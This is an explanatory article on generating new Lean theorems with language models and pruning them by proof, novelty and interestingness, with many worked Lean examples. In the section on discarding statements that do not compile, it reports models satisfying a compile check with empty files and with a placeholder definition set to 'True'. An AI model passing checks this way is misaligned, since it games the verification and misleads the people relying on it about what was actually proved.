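# Generating new theorems with language models and pruning them by interestingness

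## Formal libraries and the theorem-generating loop

Automated theorem generation uses computer programs to produce new mathematical theorems rather than prove ones already stated. Researchers have tried it since the 1950s. In the version that language models have made practical, a model takes part of a library of computer-checked mathematics, writes new statements in the same formal language and tries to prove them. A checking program discards every proof with a gap. A quality score then ranks the remaining theorems, and some systems build their next batch on the best of them. These systems often produce correct theorems that nobody would want, and many of their "new" theorems are already in the library.

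### Statements, proofs and the checker

A formal statement is a mathematical claim in a language with a fixed grammar, so a computer can read it without guessing what it means. A formal proof is a chain of steps leading to that statement, each following a fixed rule of inference. In ordinary mathematical writing, by contrast, symbols get much of their meaning from the surrounding prose, as Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, a position paper on AI and formal proof.

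A proof assistant is software for writing formal statements and proofs and checking them. Lean is a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant. Yang and colleagues introduce it with the fact that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, which looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
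```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the statement. Everything after `by` is the proof, a list of instructions called tactics. The statement needs a proof because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 = n holds by definition but 0 + n = n does not. The `induction` tactic splits the problem in two. When n is 0, both sides compute to the same value, so `rfl` (for "reflexivity") finishes the case. Otherwise n is k + 1, and the proof may assume that 0 + k = k, an assumption named `ih`. The `rw` tactic regroups 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1 and replaces 0 + k with k, which makes both sides k + 1.

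Every tactic proof starts with the statement as its goal. Each tactic turns a goal into a list of hopefully simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. A person or a program can choose the tactics. In this field, a prover is a model or program that searches for a formal proof of a given statement.

The most important part of Lean for machine-made proofs is its small kernel. According to Lean's official manual, the *Language Reference*, the kernel only checks proof terms, the low-level objects that tactics produce. A bug in a tactic therefore cannot make a false theorem pass. A language model's proof can be clumsy, but the kernel accepts it only if every step is valid.

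Lean still has loopholes, since it allows the word `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof and lets a file declare extra axioms. If an earlier lemma contains `sorry`, the editor still shows check marks beside a theorem that uses it. The command `#print axioms` exposes these gaps by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, which should be at most Lean's three standard ones. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. For high-stakes cases, it recommends the tool comparator, which rebuilds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches a statement written beforehand in a trusted setting.

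When a language model generates theorems, it writes both the statement and the proof, so nobody has checked what the statement means. If the hypotheses contradict each other, a valid proof shows only that the theorem is vacuously true.

Even a meaningful theorem can be worthless. The kernel accepts `zero_plus` above, but it is a duplicate of Lean's `Nat.zero_add`. A duplicate is a theorem that the library already contains, in the same form or in an equivalent or more general one. `zero_plus` is also trivial, since Lean's standard simplifier proves it in one step.

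Generated theorems are usually checked for novelty against Mathlib, the main community collection of definitions and proved theorems for Lean. It covers algebra, analysis, geometry and other fields, including much postgraduate mathematics. Yang and colleagues counted 161,483 theorems in it at the end of 2024. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions by 588 contributors, and the library keeps growing.

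### The loop in order

Theorem generators vary widely in their components but much less in their overall structure. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, found a common scheme across the older literature, in which a program picks some initial facts, then generates and filters until a stopping condition holds. For a language model working from a formal library, the scheme has eight steps.

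1. Choose seeds. A seed is a theorem or file of the existing library from which generation starts, and the choice fixes which part of mathematics the run explores.
2. Generate candidates. A language model writes new formal statements, which set the outer limit on what the run can find. A statement remains a candidate until it has passed every filter.
3. Prove them. The prover searches, the kernel checks, and the outcome determines which candidates count as theorems.
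4. Compare them with the library. This separates new theorems from duplicates.
5. Score them. An interestingness score, a number meant to estimate how much a theorem is worth keeping, puts the new theorems in order.
6. Prune. A cut-off on the score determines how many of them survive.
7. Feed back. The operator chooses whether the survivors become starting material for the next round, a practice known as recursive generation. A round is one pass of generating, proving, filtering and keeping.
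8. Judge. Mathematicians, or language models standing in for them, assess whether the run produced anything of value.

Real systems reorder the middle steps, mostly to save computation. Quaresma and colleagues place a quick filter for tautologies and refuted conjectures ahead of any test of interest, so that a prover doesn't work for an hour on an obvious tautology. They describe the tests of interest they collected, such as the number of symbols in a statement or the number of inferences used to derive it, as speculative and still in need of validation.

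When the prover fails in step 3, the candidate may be false, or it may be true but too hard for that prover. The loop usually drops it either way, so its output is biased towards theorems that are easy for the prover.

Step 1 also risks producing uninteresting conjectures. Quaresma and colleagues warn that conjectures made by generalising or specialising an existing theorem, or by combining it with another, are typically uninteresting because they are artificial. A language model that starts from a library file can do better, but variations on the file are the easiest thing for it to produce.

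### Solving and posing

Until recently, proofs were the scarce resource. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. People expected the work to take years. In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, finished the job in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and the finished proof uses only the three standard axioms. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that by November 9 a similar run took 30 hours. It also reported that the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups that month. The original proof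 spans tens of thousands of pages, and Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in the published papers.

Nobody had to decide what was worth stating, because the agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only about what formalization can now do.

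The Fermat run also had a built-in test of a lemma's usefulness: whether it helped to prove Fermat's theorem. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems along the way, and 29,500 of them, about 97%, went into the final proof. A human researcher occasionally told the agents which major intermediate result to pursue next. A program that generates theorems from Mathlib without a target could prove 30,000 equally valid statements, but it would have no such test to identify the many that should be discarded.

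Gangloff (2026) argues in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that "as generation becomes cheap, selection becomes the bottleneck." His point extends to AI results that are new mathematics. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The disproof was original, but Erdős had posed the question and chosen its terms. Gangloff argues that AI contributions have so far pursued a fixed objective within a mostly fixed set of concepts, whereas mathematicians also choose which questions to formulate, which definitions to write down and which results deserve their own statement.

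Automated reasoning has long distinguished posing theorems from proving them. In Problem 31 of his well-known list of 33 research problems for the field, Larry Wos asked what properties would let a program find new and interesting theorems, "as opposed to proving conjectured theorems". Quaresma and colleagues regard the problem as still open. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) presents a system built for the posing side, and reports little evidence, as of March 2026, that AI could formulate interesting questions and definitions of its own. The system did arrive at homology, a standard way of detecting holes in shapes, but mathematicians have had homology for over a century. The paper also notes that posing and solving are hard to separate in practice, because the limits of what anyone can prove restrict which statements are worth considering.

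### Earlier discovery programs

The simplest way to generate theorems is to start from the axioms, apply every rule of inference in every possible way, and list the results. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon used this procedure, the "British Museum algorithm", as a baseline in 1957. It discards nothing, and Gangloff remarks that it yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics. Hao Wang met the same difficulty in the late 1950s with a program that generated large numbers of formulas in propositional logic. *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024) describes the central challenge for such early systems as finding the statements of real interest among the many they produced.

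Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, was the first famous attempt to build the sifting into the search. AM began with a small stock of elementary concepts and rules for making new ones. A large body of heuristics, or hand-written rules of thumb, steered it towards promising topics, and others rated each discovery for utility and "interestingness". Discoveries then became material for later ones, so AM already had the feedback step, but it eventually stalled. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributes this to AM's inability to discover the new, specialised heuristics needed in each new field it reached. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) observes that, despite the excitement AM had caused, no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared.

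Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, a program from the mid-1980s, conjectured inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines) and tested each one on a stored collection of graphs. A conjecture had to hold for every stored graph and pass what Fajtlowicz called the Dalmatian heuristic, which requires a better bound than all earlier conjectures on at least one graph. For lower bounds on a quantity α, with f₁, …, fₖ already accepted, a candidate f survives if f(G) ≤ α(G) for every stored graph G and f(G) > max(f₁(G), …, fₖ(G)) for at least one.

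Suppose α equals 3, 3 and 6 on three stored graphs and the accepted conjectures guarantee 2, 3 and 5. A candidate that guarantees 1, 3 and 4 holds for all three graphs but improves no bound, so Graffiti drops it. A candidate that guarantees 3, 1 and 2 is worse on two graphs but raises the first bound from 2 to 3, so Graffiti keeps it. The rule worked well enough for Graffiti's conjectures to inspire a long series of papers by graph theorists. But Graffiti did not prove its conjectures, so a graph outside the collection could refute any of them. A conjecture also had to be new only relative to Graffiti's earlier output, which is a far easier standard than being new to mathematics. Davila notes that the search has no natural end, because a richer set of formulas can keep producing candidates that pass.

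Simon Colton's HR, from the late 1990s, comes closest to the modern loop. It built new concepts out of old ones with general production rules. For instance, it could count the divisors of each number, pick out the numbers with exactly two, which are the primes, and then conjecture that no prime is a square. *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, describes how a separate theorem prover, Otter, tried to prove each conjecture while another program, MACE, looked for counterexamples. HR then scored each concept by its own properties and by the theorems and proofs that involved it, and built next on the concepts with the best scores. HR's developers chose those measures by hand. A recent successor, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), uses a program to search for good measures instead, although Gangloff objects that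 the search still judges them by a single criterion, the production of concepts.

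## Generating candidate statements and proving them

Colton's HR built its conjectures with handwritten production rules. A language model trained on mathematics and Lean code needs no such rules, because it can write a plausible formal statement on request. Someone still has to choose what to show the model and what to ask for. LeanConjecturer prompts a model for variations on the theorems in a library file. MathlibLemma prompts for useful facts missing from the library. LeanNavigator collects the intermediate goals a program reaches while exploring proofs, so each of its statements comes with a proof.

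### Variations on a library file

*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that writes new statements in the style of an existing Mathlib file, to give provers more practice material. Lean's standard libraries contain less than a gigabyte of text, which is very little for training a language model.

It begins by extracting the file's context. A language model that writes conjectures and proofs in one go often imports libraries that don't exist and relies on made-up lemmas, so Onda and colleagues leave the surrounding code to an ordinary program. The program adds standard import lines and copies the seed file's variable declarations and opened namespaces, which settle what names like `X` and `s` refer to. The model, OpenAI's o3, reads the seed file and writes bare statements that should be "similar but not identical" to the theorems in it. For a file about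 topology, a complete candidate might look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib
import Aesop

variable {X : Type*} [TopologicalSpace X] {s t : Set X}
open Filter Topology Set

theorem candidate : IsOpen s → interior s = s := by sorry
```

Only the last line comes from the model. It states that an open set equals its interior, the largest open set inside it.

Lean compiles the candidate as it stands, and if the only message is a warning about the `sorry`, the statement is well-formed. The pipeline then replaces `sorry` with `exact?`, a tactic that looks for a single known theorem that proves the goal. Here it finds Mathlib's `IsOpen.interior_eq`, which states the same fact, so the pipeline drops the candidate as a duplicate. Earlier candidates stay loaded during this search, so `exact?` also catches repeats of them. If `exact?` fails, the pipeline tries `aesop`, a general-purpose tactic that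 searches for a proof. A statement that `aesop` proves counts as trivial.

The pipeline writes valid, new candidates to a fresh file without proofs, then uses that file as the seed for another pass, up to a limit of 15 passes. In contrast, the system in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reuses theorems it has proved. Onda and colleagues ran the pipeline on 40 Mathlib files, and 25 were still yielding new candidates at the limit.

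| Candidates remaining | Total | Average per file |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 12,289 | 307.2 |
| Well-formed | 10,950 | 273.8 |
| Also not matched by `exact?` | 4,130 | 103.25 |
| Also not proved by `aesop` | 3,776 | 94.4 |

The paper's abstract mentions 3,776 conjectures and also 103.25 "novel conjectures per seed file", which would make 4,130. The larger figure counts candidates that compiled and that `exact?` could not match. The smaller figure leaves out the 354 of these that `aesop` then proved. So 31% of what the model wrote survived every check. Most of the losses came from `exact?`, which removed 6,820, or 62%, of the candidates that compiled. Neither figure counts theorems, because the 3,776 survivors have no proofs at this point.

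The number of candidates depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. One seed file, on commutators in group theory, contains a single theorem. From this file, a prompt without the phrase "as many as possible" produced one candidate, which did not compile. Adding the phrase produced 412 candidates, including 108 valid ones that `aesop` could not prove.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model specialised in Lean, later proved some of the conjectures. Many of these concern semi-open sets, which are sets contained in the closure of their own interior. One theorem is that the union of two semi-open sets is semi-open, which is a routine fact. Another is that if A is semi-open, then the interior of A lies inside the interior of A's closure. This is a known fact about all sets, and the proof never uses the assumption that A is semi-open.

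When a model is prompted for variations, about 89% of the candidates compile without any repair, and the operator can aim the generator at one area by choosing the seed. The weakness is that Onda and colleagues ask for "slight variations". *PhysProver* (2026), a project on theorem proving for physics, asks for more. Its prompt gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lemma with its context and proof and requests ten variants that change the assumptions or generalise the structures involved, and that differ significantly in mathematical content. A compiler cannot check whether the variants meet these requirements.

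### Facts that the library lacks

Mathematicians constantly use small facts without stopping to prove them. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, call these facts folklore lemmas and argue that their absence from Mathlib is a major obstacle to everyday formalization. After a 2023 project to formalize a proof in additive combinatorics, the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that the interesting parts had been comparatively easy and that the "technical obvious steps" took longest. Language models have the same problem, because a model that cannot cite a fact has to prove it in the middle of a longer proof.

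MathlibLemma gives GPT-5.1 the full text of a Mathlib file, tells it that many obvious lemmas are still missing, and asks for at least 100 of them. Some should connect the file's topic to other topics, and none should be renamings or provable by basic tactics. GPT-5.1 then judges whether each statement is mathematically correct, ignoring errors in the Lean code. It uses Lean's error messages to repair the code of the statements it accepts, for up to ten rounds.

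GPT-5.1 proposed 9,148 statements from 109 seed files and accepted 6,150 as correct. After repair, 4,317 compiled. `aesop` proved 289 of those immediately, and seven models together proved 1,506 of the remaining 4,028. The run cost about $700 in paid model use, or 46 cents per proved lemma.

The case for this method is that someone may need the lemmas it produces. Liu and colleagues picked six proved lemmas, tidied them and submitted them to Mathlib. Liu and colleagues had three merged and one rejected as redundant, and they did not pursue the other two. One of the merged lemmas says that if two random variables are equal except on a set of probability zero, then their central moments, such as the variance, are equal. This is not a discovery, but people who formalize probability will want to cite it. Six hand-picked lemmas are weak evidence of the quality of the other 1,500. Liu and colleagues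 did not submit them all because Mathlib's reviewers are volunteers.

GPT-5.1 is also given just one file and does not search the rest of Mathlib, so it can only guess which lemmas are missing. The same model generates, judges and repairs the statements, so the collection reflects one model's judgments about what counts as folklore.

### Statements taken from proof steps

Each goal that a tactic produces, together with the hypotheses available at that point, forms a proof state, which is itself a statement one could try to prove. Yin and Gao (2025) use this to generate theorems in *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs*. Their program, LeanNavigator, starts from a Mathlib theorem, applies many different tactics and records the results as a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are tactics. If a path leads from a state to a finished proof,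 the state becomes a new theorem and the path becomes its proof.

Their example starts from a rule for inverses in group theory, (a * b)⁻¹ = b⁻¹ * a⁻¹. One tactic puts a factor of 1 in front of the right-hand side. Another replaces that 1 with (a * b)⁻¹ * (a * b), which equals 1. The resulting state is a new theorem:

(a * b)⁻¹ = (a * b)⁻¹ * (a * b) * (b⁻¹ * a⁻¹)

Some tactics lead to a state whose goal is false or too hard to prove. LeanNavigator never finds a path from such a state to a finished proof, so it never records the state as a theorem.

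The main difficulty is the number of possible tactics. Almost any Mathlib theorem can serve as a rewriting step, so there are hundreds of thousands of options at each state. Yin and Gao turn known tactics into templates by replacing the variable names with blanks, then train a small neural network to place each state close to the templates that suit it. At each state, the program retrieves the 100 nearest templates, fills in the blanks and tries up to 200 concrete tactics, each of which takes about 0.12 seconds. The search on a theorem stops after 30 minutes or 200,000 steps, and the program keeps states that are at most eight tactics from a finished proof. In 28 days, 24 parallel processes produced 4.7 million theorems, about 40 times as many as the 112,000 Mathlib theorems used to train ReProver, an earlier prover.

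This method needs no separate prover and can't produce a false theorem. A small model trained on its output solved 39 of 117 exercises from a Lean textbook, against 30 for ReProver, and 104 of 493 competition problems, against 99. These results are evidence that the theorems are useful for training a prover, which is a much lower standard than being useful to a mathematician. The search doesn't select for statements that anyone would want, and the group-theory example is a known rule with a factor of 1 written in a more complicated form.

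### Discarding statements that do not compile

Whichever way a system writes its candidates, some of them will be bad, and the easiest to catch are those that Lean cannot make sense of:

```lean
theorem number_is_open (x : ℝ) : IsOpen x := by sorry
```

Only a set can be open, and `x` is a real number, so Lean reports a type mismatch. LeanConjecturer drops such candidates, which made up 11% of its output. MathlibLemma tries to repair them. Of the statements GPT-5.1 had accepted as correct, 77% eventually compiled in foundational topics such as basic analysis and matrices, compared with 61% in abstract ones such as category theory.

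The repair loop ends when Lean reports no more errors, but the repairs may have changed the statement so that it no longer expresses the original idea. Liu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their pipeline.

Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, used language models to translate theorems from research papers into Lean and found that successful compilation guarantees very little. Porto first accepted any file that compiled, and all five files in the first run were empty. After Porto began requiring at least one real declaration, a model produced the placeholder `def CongruentNumber := True` in place of the definition of congruent numbers (the possible areas of right triangles with rational sides). A generator that writes its own definitions faces the same risk, because a theorem that relies on a placeholder proves nothing about the intended concept.

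### Discarding false statements

LeanConjecturer doesn't check whether candidates are false. It discards those that `exact?` or `aesop` can prove, which removes thousands of true statements. Neither tactic can prove a false statement from Mathlib, so a false candidate that compiles is kept unless it repeats an earlier one. The 3,776 survivors therefore contain a larger share of false statements than the 10,950 well-formed candidates did, and Onda and colleagues warn that some of the survivors may be false.

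Many false candidates are nearly right. This one lacks a condition:

```lean
theorem div_self_always (x : ℝ) : x / x = 1 := by sorry
```

Lean defines any real number divided by zero to be 0, so at x = 0 the statement amounts to 0 = 1. Mathlib contains many such default values, and a model that reasons as in ordinary mathematics will overlook them. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) includes a prompt for judging formal statements that lists these corner cases and tells the judging model to look for missing conditions on integrals and infinite sums.

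Asking a language model whether a statement is true takes little compute, but the answers are unreliable, since models both reject valid statements and accept false ones. Liu and colleagues examined 53 statements that GPT-5.1 had rejected as wrong and found that 46% were valid. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, reports that three false target statements passed several rounds of checking by the AI agent before a human constructed explicit counterexamples.

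A counterexample settles the matter, and for simple statements a computer can find one by random testing. Lean has a tactic for this called `plausible`. Its documentation, *Plausible.Tactic*, includes this case:

```lean
example (x : Nat) (h : 2 ∣ x) : x < 100 := by plausible
-- Found problems!  x := 258
```

The statement is that every even number is below 100, and the tactic tries even numbers until it finds a counterexample. In another example, from the *Plausible* page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, the tactic refutes the claim that two arrays of the same size must be equal by finding one that contains only 0 and another that contains only 1. For a new type of object, the user has to supply code that generates samples. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, argue that the complexity of higher-order logic limits such tools in much of mathematics. Generating a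 useful random topological space is much harder than generating a random number.

Where testing fails, a prover can try to prove the negation of the statement. For the division example, the proof is short:

```lean
theorem div_self_always_false : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  norm_num at h0
```

The proof assumes the claim for all x, applies it to 0 and uses the calculation tactic `norm_num` to derive the contradiction 0 = 1. The negation has to cover the whole statement, including "for all x". Negating only the conclusion would give the claim that x / x is never 1, which is also false, so the prover could prove neither this version nor the original. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) negates the whole statement, including all hypotheses, when its prover has failed to solve it.

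Li and colleagues train models to search for counterexamples. To create practice problems, they take a proved theorem saying that every x with properties H₁ and H₂ also has property C, and delete H₁. The model then has to find an x that has H₂ but lacks C, and prove in Lean that it does. Applying this to theorems from Mathlib and other sources gave them about 575,000 problems. Their trained model succeeded on the first attempt 47% to 74% more often, in relative terms, than the strongest existing model they compared it with. Deleting a hypothesis doesn't always make a theorem false, because the original proof may have used an assumption it didn't need. Both outcomes are useful to a generator, since one gives a counterexample and the other a more general theorem.

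Graph theory allows much heavier testing, because computers can store and measure graphs in bulk. Pastorek (2026), in *AutoGraphForge*, extends the Graffiti line of programs with a collection of about 348,000 graphs. If a conjecture holds on all of them, algorithms then search for a counterexample. Every counterexample goes into the small table of graphs from which the program generates its next conjectures, so the same mistake can't recur. After several rounds, 6,522 conjectures survived the tests and a filter for known results. They remain conjectures, because Pastorek has tested the proving stage only on trivial inequalities. Pastorek also warns that when such a program "refutes" a well-established conjecture, the cause is almost always a bug in the code that measures the graphs.

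A disproved statement can sometimes be fixed instead of discarded. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on a collection of open conjectures written in Lean and let it submit either a proof or a disproof. Several short disproofs revealed errors in the formal statements, such as a missing hypothesis in one version of the Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample often shows what to add. In the division example, the counterexample x = 0 suggests adding the condition x ≠ 0, which makes the statement true.

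To get the right conditions from the start, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list the necessary hypotheses before writing each statement. After human review, six of the 123 statements that compiled still had no proof, compared with seven of 123 with the original prompt.

### Discarding vacuous statements

This theorem is vacuous, because its hypotheses contradict each other:

```lean
theorem strange (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x ^ 2 < x) : x = 7 := by sorry
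```

A square is never negative, so no negative number is larger than its own square, and the conclusion could be anything. Attempts to refute it will fail, because it is true. The right test keeps the hypotheses and replaces the conclusion with `False`:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x ^ 2 < x) : False := by
  linarith [sq_nonneg x]
```

If Lean accepts a proof of `False` from a candidate's hypotheses, the hypotheses are contradictory and the candidate is worthless. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) applied this test to statements that a model had translated from informal problems. One rejected statement assumed that z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 for every complex number z, which fails at z = 1. After this test and a quality rating by a model, 712,073 statements remained.

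Finding an object that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses shows that they are consistent. Failing to derive `False` from them is weaker evidence, since a contradiction may be hard to find. The number 2 is such an object for a theorem about real numbers greater than 1, but building an example of an elaborate algebraic structure may take more work than the proof.

LeanNavigator also needs this filter, even though all its theorems have proofs. Proofs by cases routinely pass through impossible cases, such as n = 0 when n is known to be positive, and each of these is a provable state with contradictory hypotheses.

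### Discarding statements that automation proves

Some candidates are true and meaningful, but a standard tactic proves them at once:

```lean
example : ∀ n : ℕ, Even n → Even (n + 0) := by norm_num
```

Liu and colleagues found that `aesop` alone proved 6.7% of MathlibLemma's compiled statements, even though the prompt had forbidden such statements. The share rose from 4.1% in foundational topics to 10.8% in abstract ones. Porto tests whether a statement is trivial with six tactics, starting with fast, specialised ones and ending with `aesop`. Each gets ten seconds, except `aesop`, which gets thirty, and the statement counts as trivial if any of them proves it. On a test set of 24 theorems, the tactics proved six, including one that a language model wrote when Porto asked it for an original theorem about even numbers.

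Porto stresses that the result depends on the formal wording, the tactics and the time limit as well as on the mathematics. For example, `aesop` proved one formal version of the statement that a sum of four even numbers is even, but on an earlier, more complicated version it ran for more than ten times the time limit without finishing.

The filter can also be too harsh. `norm_num` has a built-in shortcut that proves the famous theorem that √2 is irrational, so Porto switches the tactic off for statements about irrational numbers. Very easy statements can still pass the filter. For example, the tactics did not prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², a standard first exercise in induction, which the tactics don't attempt on their own.

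### What "unproved" means

After filtering, a prover attempts the remaining statements and usually fails on many of them. A failure means only that this prover found no proof within its budget.

Liu and colleagues gave each of seven models one attempt at proving each of 4,028 statements, plus two chances to correct the proof. The best model proved 19% of the statements, about half of the 37% that the seven models proved together.

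Human experts then tried to prove 138 of the unproved statements, with access to all of Mathlib, search tools and AI assistance. They proved 107, or 78%. Of the other 31, 25 lacked a hypothesis, five were false as stated, and one appeared to be true but required too much supporting work. In a second sample, drawn from five seed files, the experts proved 79 of 94. If the 78% rate held for all 2,522 unproved statements, about 1,970 of them would be provable, more than the 1,506 the pipeline proved. This estimate is rough because the sample was spread evenly over seed files rather than drawn at random from the whole set.

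The models in that experiment date from 2025. Provers have improved a great deal since, but their results still depend on the budget. Moalla and colleagues tested provers on 100 research-level statements with known solutions. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, their system solved 66 with a limit of $25 per statement and 73 with a limit of $150. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 66 for less than $9 per statement and eventually solved 78. Results also depend on the software around the model. With a limit of $20 per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 of 100 university competition problems in one agent program and 69 in another.

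Provers also fail more often in some areas of mathematics than in others, so keeping only proved theorems shifts a collection towards the subjects its prover handles best, even if the candidates were well balanced. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained on Mathlib, proved 27% of the foundational statements but only 8% of the abstract ones. GPT-5.1 with a small amount of reasoning proved 22% and 19%. Foundational topics made up 45% of the 4,028 candidates and 57% of the lemmas that the seven models proved.

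Keeping only the unproved statements, on the assumption that they are the interesting ones, has the opposite problem, because it keeps false statements along with hard ones. Onda and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 192 of their topology conjectures without removing the false ones, and it proved 47 of them with 128 attempts at each. After 34 rounds of further training, the number of successful attempts more than doubled, from 2,285 to 5,307, but the number of conjectures proved rose only to 50. The other 142 are a mixture of false and hard statements, and additional attempts by the same model did little to separate them.

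*AI4SLT* still recommends rechecking a statement when a `sorry` persists in its proof. In its three cases, the agent kept leaving `sorry` in place and proposing ever more drastic restructurings of the proof, when the problem was that the statement was false. But Moalla and colleagues tell their agent that "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" is a fallacy, and that a disproof requires a counterexample or a proof of the negation.

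A generator can sort candidates into proved, disproved and undecided, and return to the undecided ones when a better prover appears. Moalla and colleagues' system settled eight of 236 statements that a public collection listed as open. LeanFrontier, a project in Reservoir, tries quick tactics on both a conjecture and its negation before accepting the conjecture as open. It also limits each contributor's unresolved conjectures in proportion to the theorems they have proved, to keep people from filling the library with guesses.

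## Checking whether a theorem is already known

A proof that the kernel accepts shows that a candidate is true. The next step in the loop is to check whether it is new. This check can remove most of a run's output, as it did for LeanConjecturer.

Logical equivalence is not a useful definition of a duplicate, because any two proved theorems are equivalent. Both are true, so each implies the other. By this standard, 2 + 2 = 4 would duplicate Fermat's Last Theorem. A useful definition must be narrower, such as requiring a routine route from one statement to the other that uses the proof of neither. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (Leßmann, Henniger et al., 2026) also points out that no program can decide equivalence for arbitrary formal statements, because that is the same problem as proving arbitrary theorems.

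### Five grades of duplication

If a and b are natural numbers, and each divides the other, then a = b. This fact is in the core library that comes with Lean. The documentation page Lean's *Init.Data.Nat.Dvd* gives the statement, in which ∣ means "divides":

```lean
theorem Nat.dvd_antisymm {m n : Nat} : m ∣ n → n ∣ m → m = n
```

A generator could produce the same fact again in several forms (the proofs are left out here):

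```lean
-- A renamed copy
theorem renamed {a b : ℕ} (h₁ : a ∣ b) (h₂ : b ∣ a) : a = b

-- An unfolded copy
theorem unfolded {a b : ℕ} (h₁ : ∃ c, b = a * c) (h₂ : ∃ d, a = b * d) : a = b

-- One library step away
theorem one_step {a b : ℕ} (h₁ : b % a = 0) (h₂ : a % b = 0) : a = b

-- A special case
theorem special {a b : ℕ} (ha : Even a) (h₁ : a ∣ b) (h₂ : b ∣ a) : a = b
```

The renamed copy changes only the variable names. The unfolded copy replaces "a divides b" with its definition, that b = a · c for some c. The hypotheses of `one_step` are that dividing b by a leaves remainder 0, and vice versa. The library lemma `Nat.dvd_of_mod_eq_zero` turns each into a divisibility, and the original theorem then completes the proof. The special case adds the needless assumption that a is even.

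`Nat.dvd_antisymm` is itself a special case of `dvd_antisymm`, a Mathlib theorem with the same conclusion for any system α that meets three conditions. `CommMonoidWithZero` requires a zero and a commutative multiplication, and `IsCancelMulZero` requires that nonzero factors cancel. The last condition, `Subsingleton αˣ`, requires that 1 be the only element with a multiplicative inverse. The integers fail it because −1 also has an inverse, so 2 and −2 divide each other without being equal.

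The last grade is a published result that the library lacks. If Lean had no theorem about mutual divisibility, the example would belong here, because it is a standard fact of elementary number theory. Searching a formal library would not show that it is already known.

### Comparing formal statements

Comparing two statements character by character would miss even the renamed copy. Lean's internal form refers to variables by position instead of by name, so the copy becomes identical to the original once Lean has parsed both. Mathlib's duplicate-declarations linter compares statements in this form, after sorting their variables and hypotheses so that order doesn't matter. It doesn't unfold definitions, so it misses the unfolded copy.

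Two expressions are definitionally equal if they become the same once Lean unfolds definitions and carries out computations. A test for definitional equality finds the unfolded copy but misses a copy that lists the two hypotheses in the opposite order, because unfolding does not swap them.

Leßmann and colleagues combine unfolding with reordering. Their program uses eight rewriting rules to turn each statement into a flat list of variables, hypotheses and conclusions. Applied to the divisibility example, the rules unfold "a divides b" into "there is a c with b = a · c" and then make c a variable in its own right. The result is:

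- variables: a, b, c, d
- hypotheses: b = a · c and a = b · d
- conclusion: a = b

Joining a theorem's hypotheses with "and", reversing their order, or concluding b = a instead of a = b produces the same list, apart from names and order. The program gives each list a signature that doesn't depend on order, and compares only statements with the same signature. For each match, it builds a Lean proof that the two statements imply each other. This proof uses neither theorem, so it would be valid even if both were unproved.

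The program took about half an hour to process 286,264 statements from Lean's core library, Mathlib and a smaller library called Batteries. It found 8,309 duplicate pairs. Of these, 76% were already definitionally equal, and the other 2,016 needed the reordering rules. Only 1,747 of the duplicates were redundant proofs, about 0.6% of the statements. The collection also includes automatically generated variants and old names that the library keeps for compatibility, which nobody proved twice.

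The method still misses some rewordings. It treats "P if and only if Q" as different from the pair "P implies Q" and "Q implies P". It also doesn't unfold ordinary definitions, such as the one for injective functions, because unfolding everything would make the statements enormous. It can't match `one_step`, which needs a library fact about remainders, or the special case, which is weaker than the original.

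### Searching the library for a proof

The `exact?` tactic also finds special cases of known theorems, because it fills in a theorem's variables to make its conclusion match the goal, as *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) explains. The tactic can ignore the assumption that a is even. Mathlib's general theorem would also prove the natural-number version, since Lean can automatically confirm that the natural numbers meet the three conditions.

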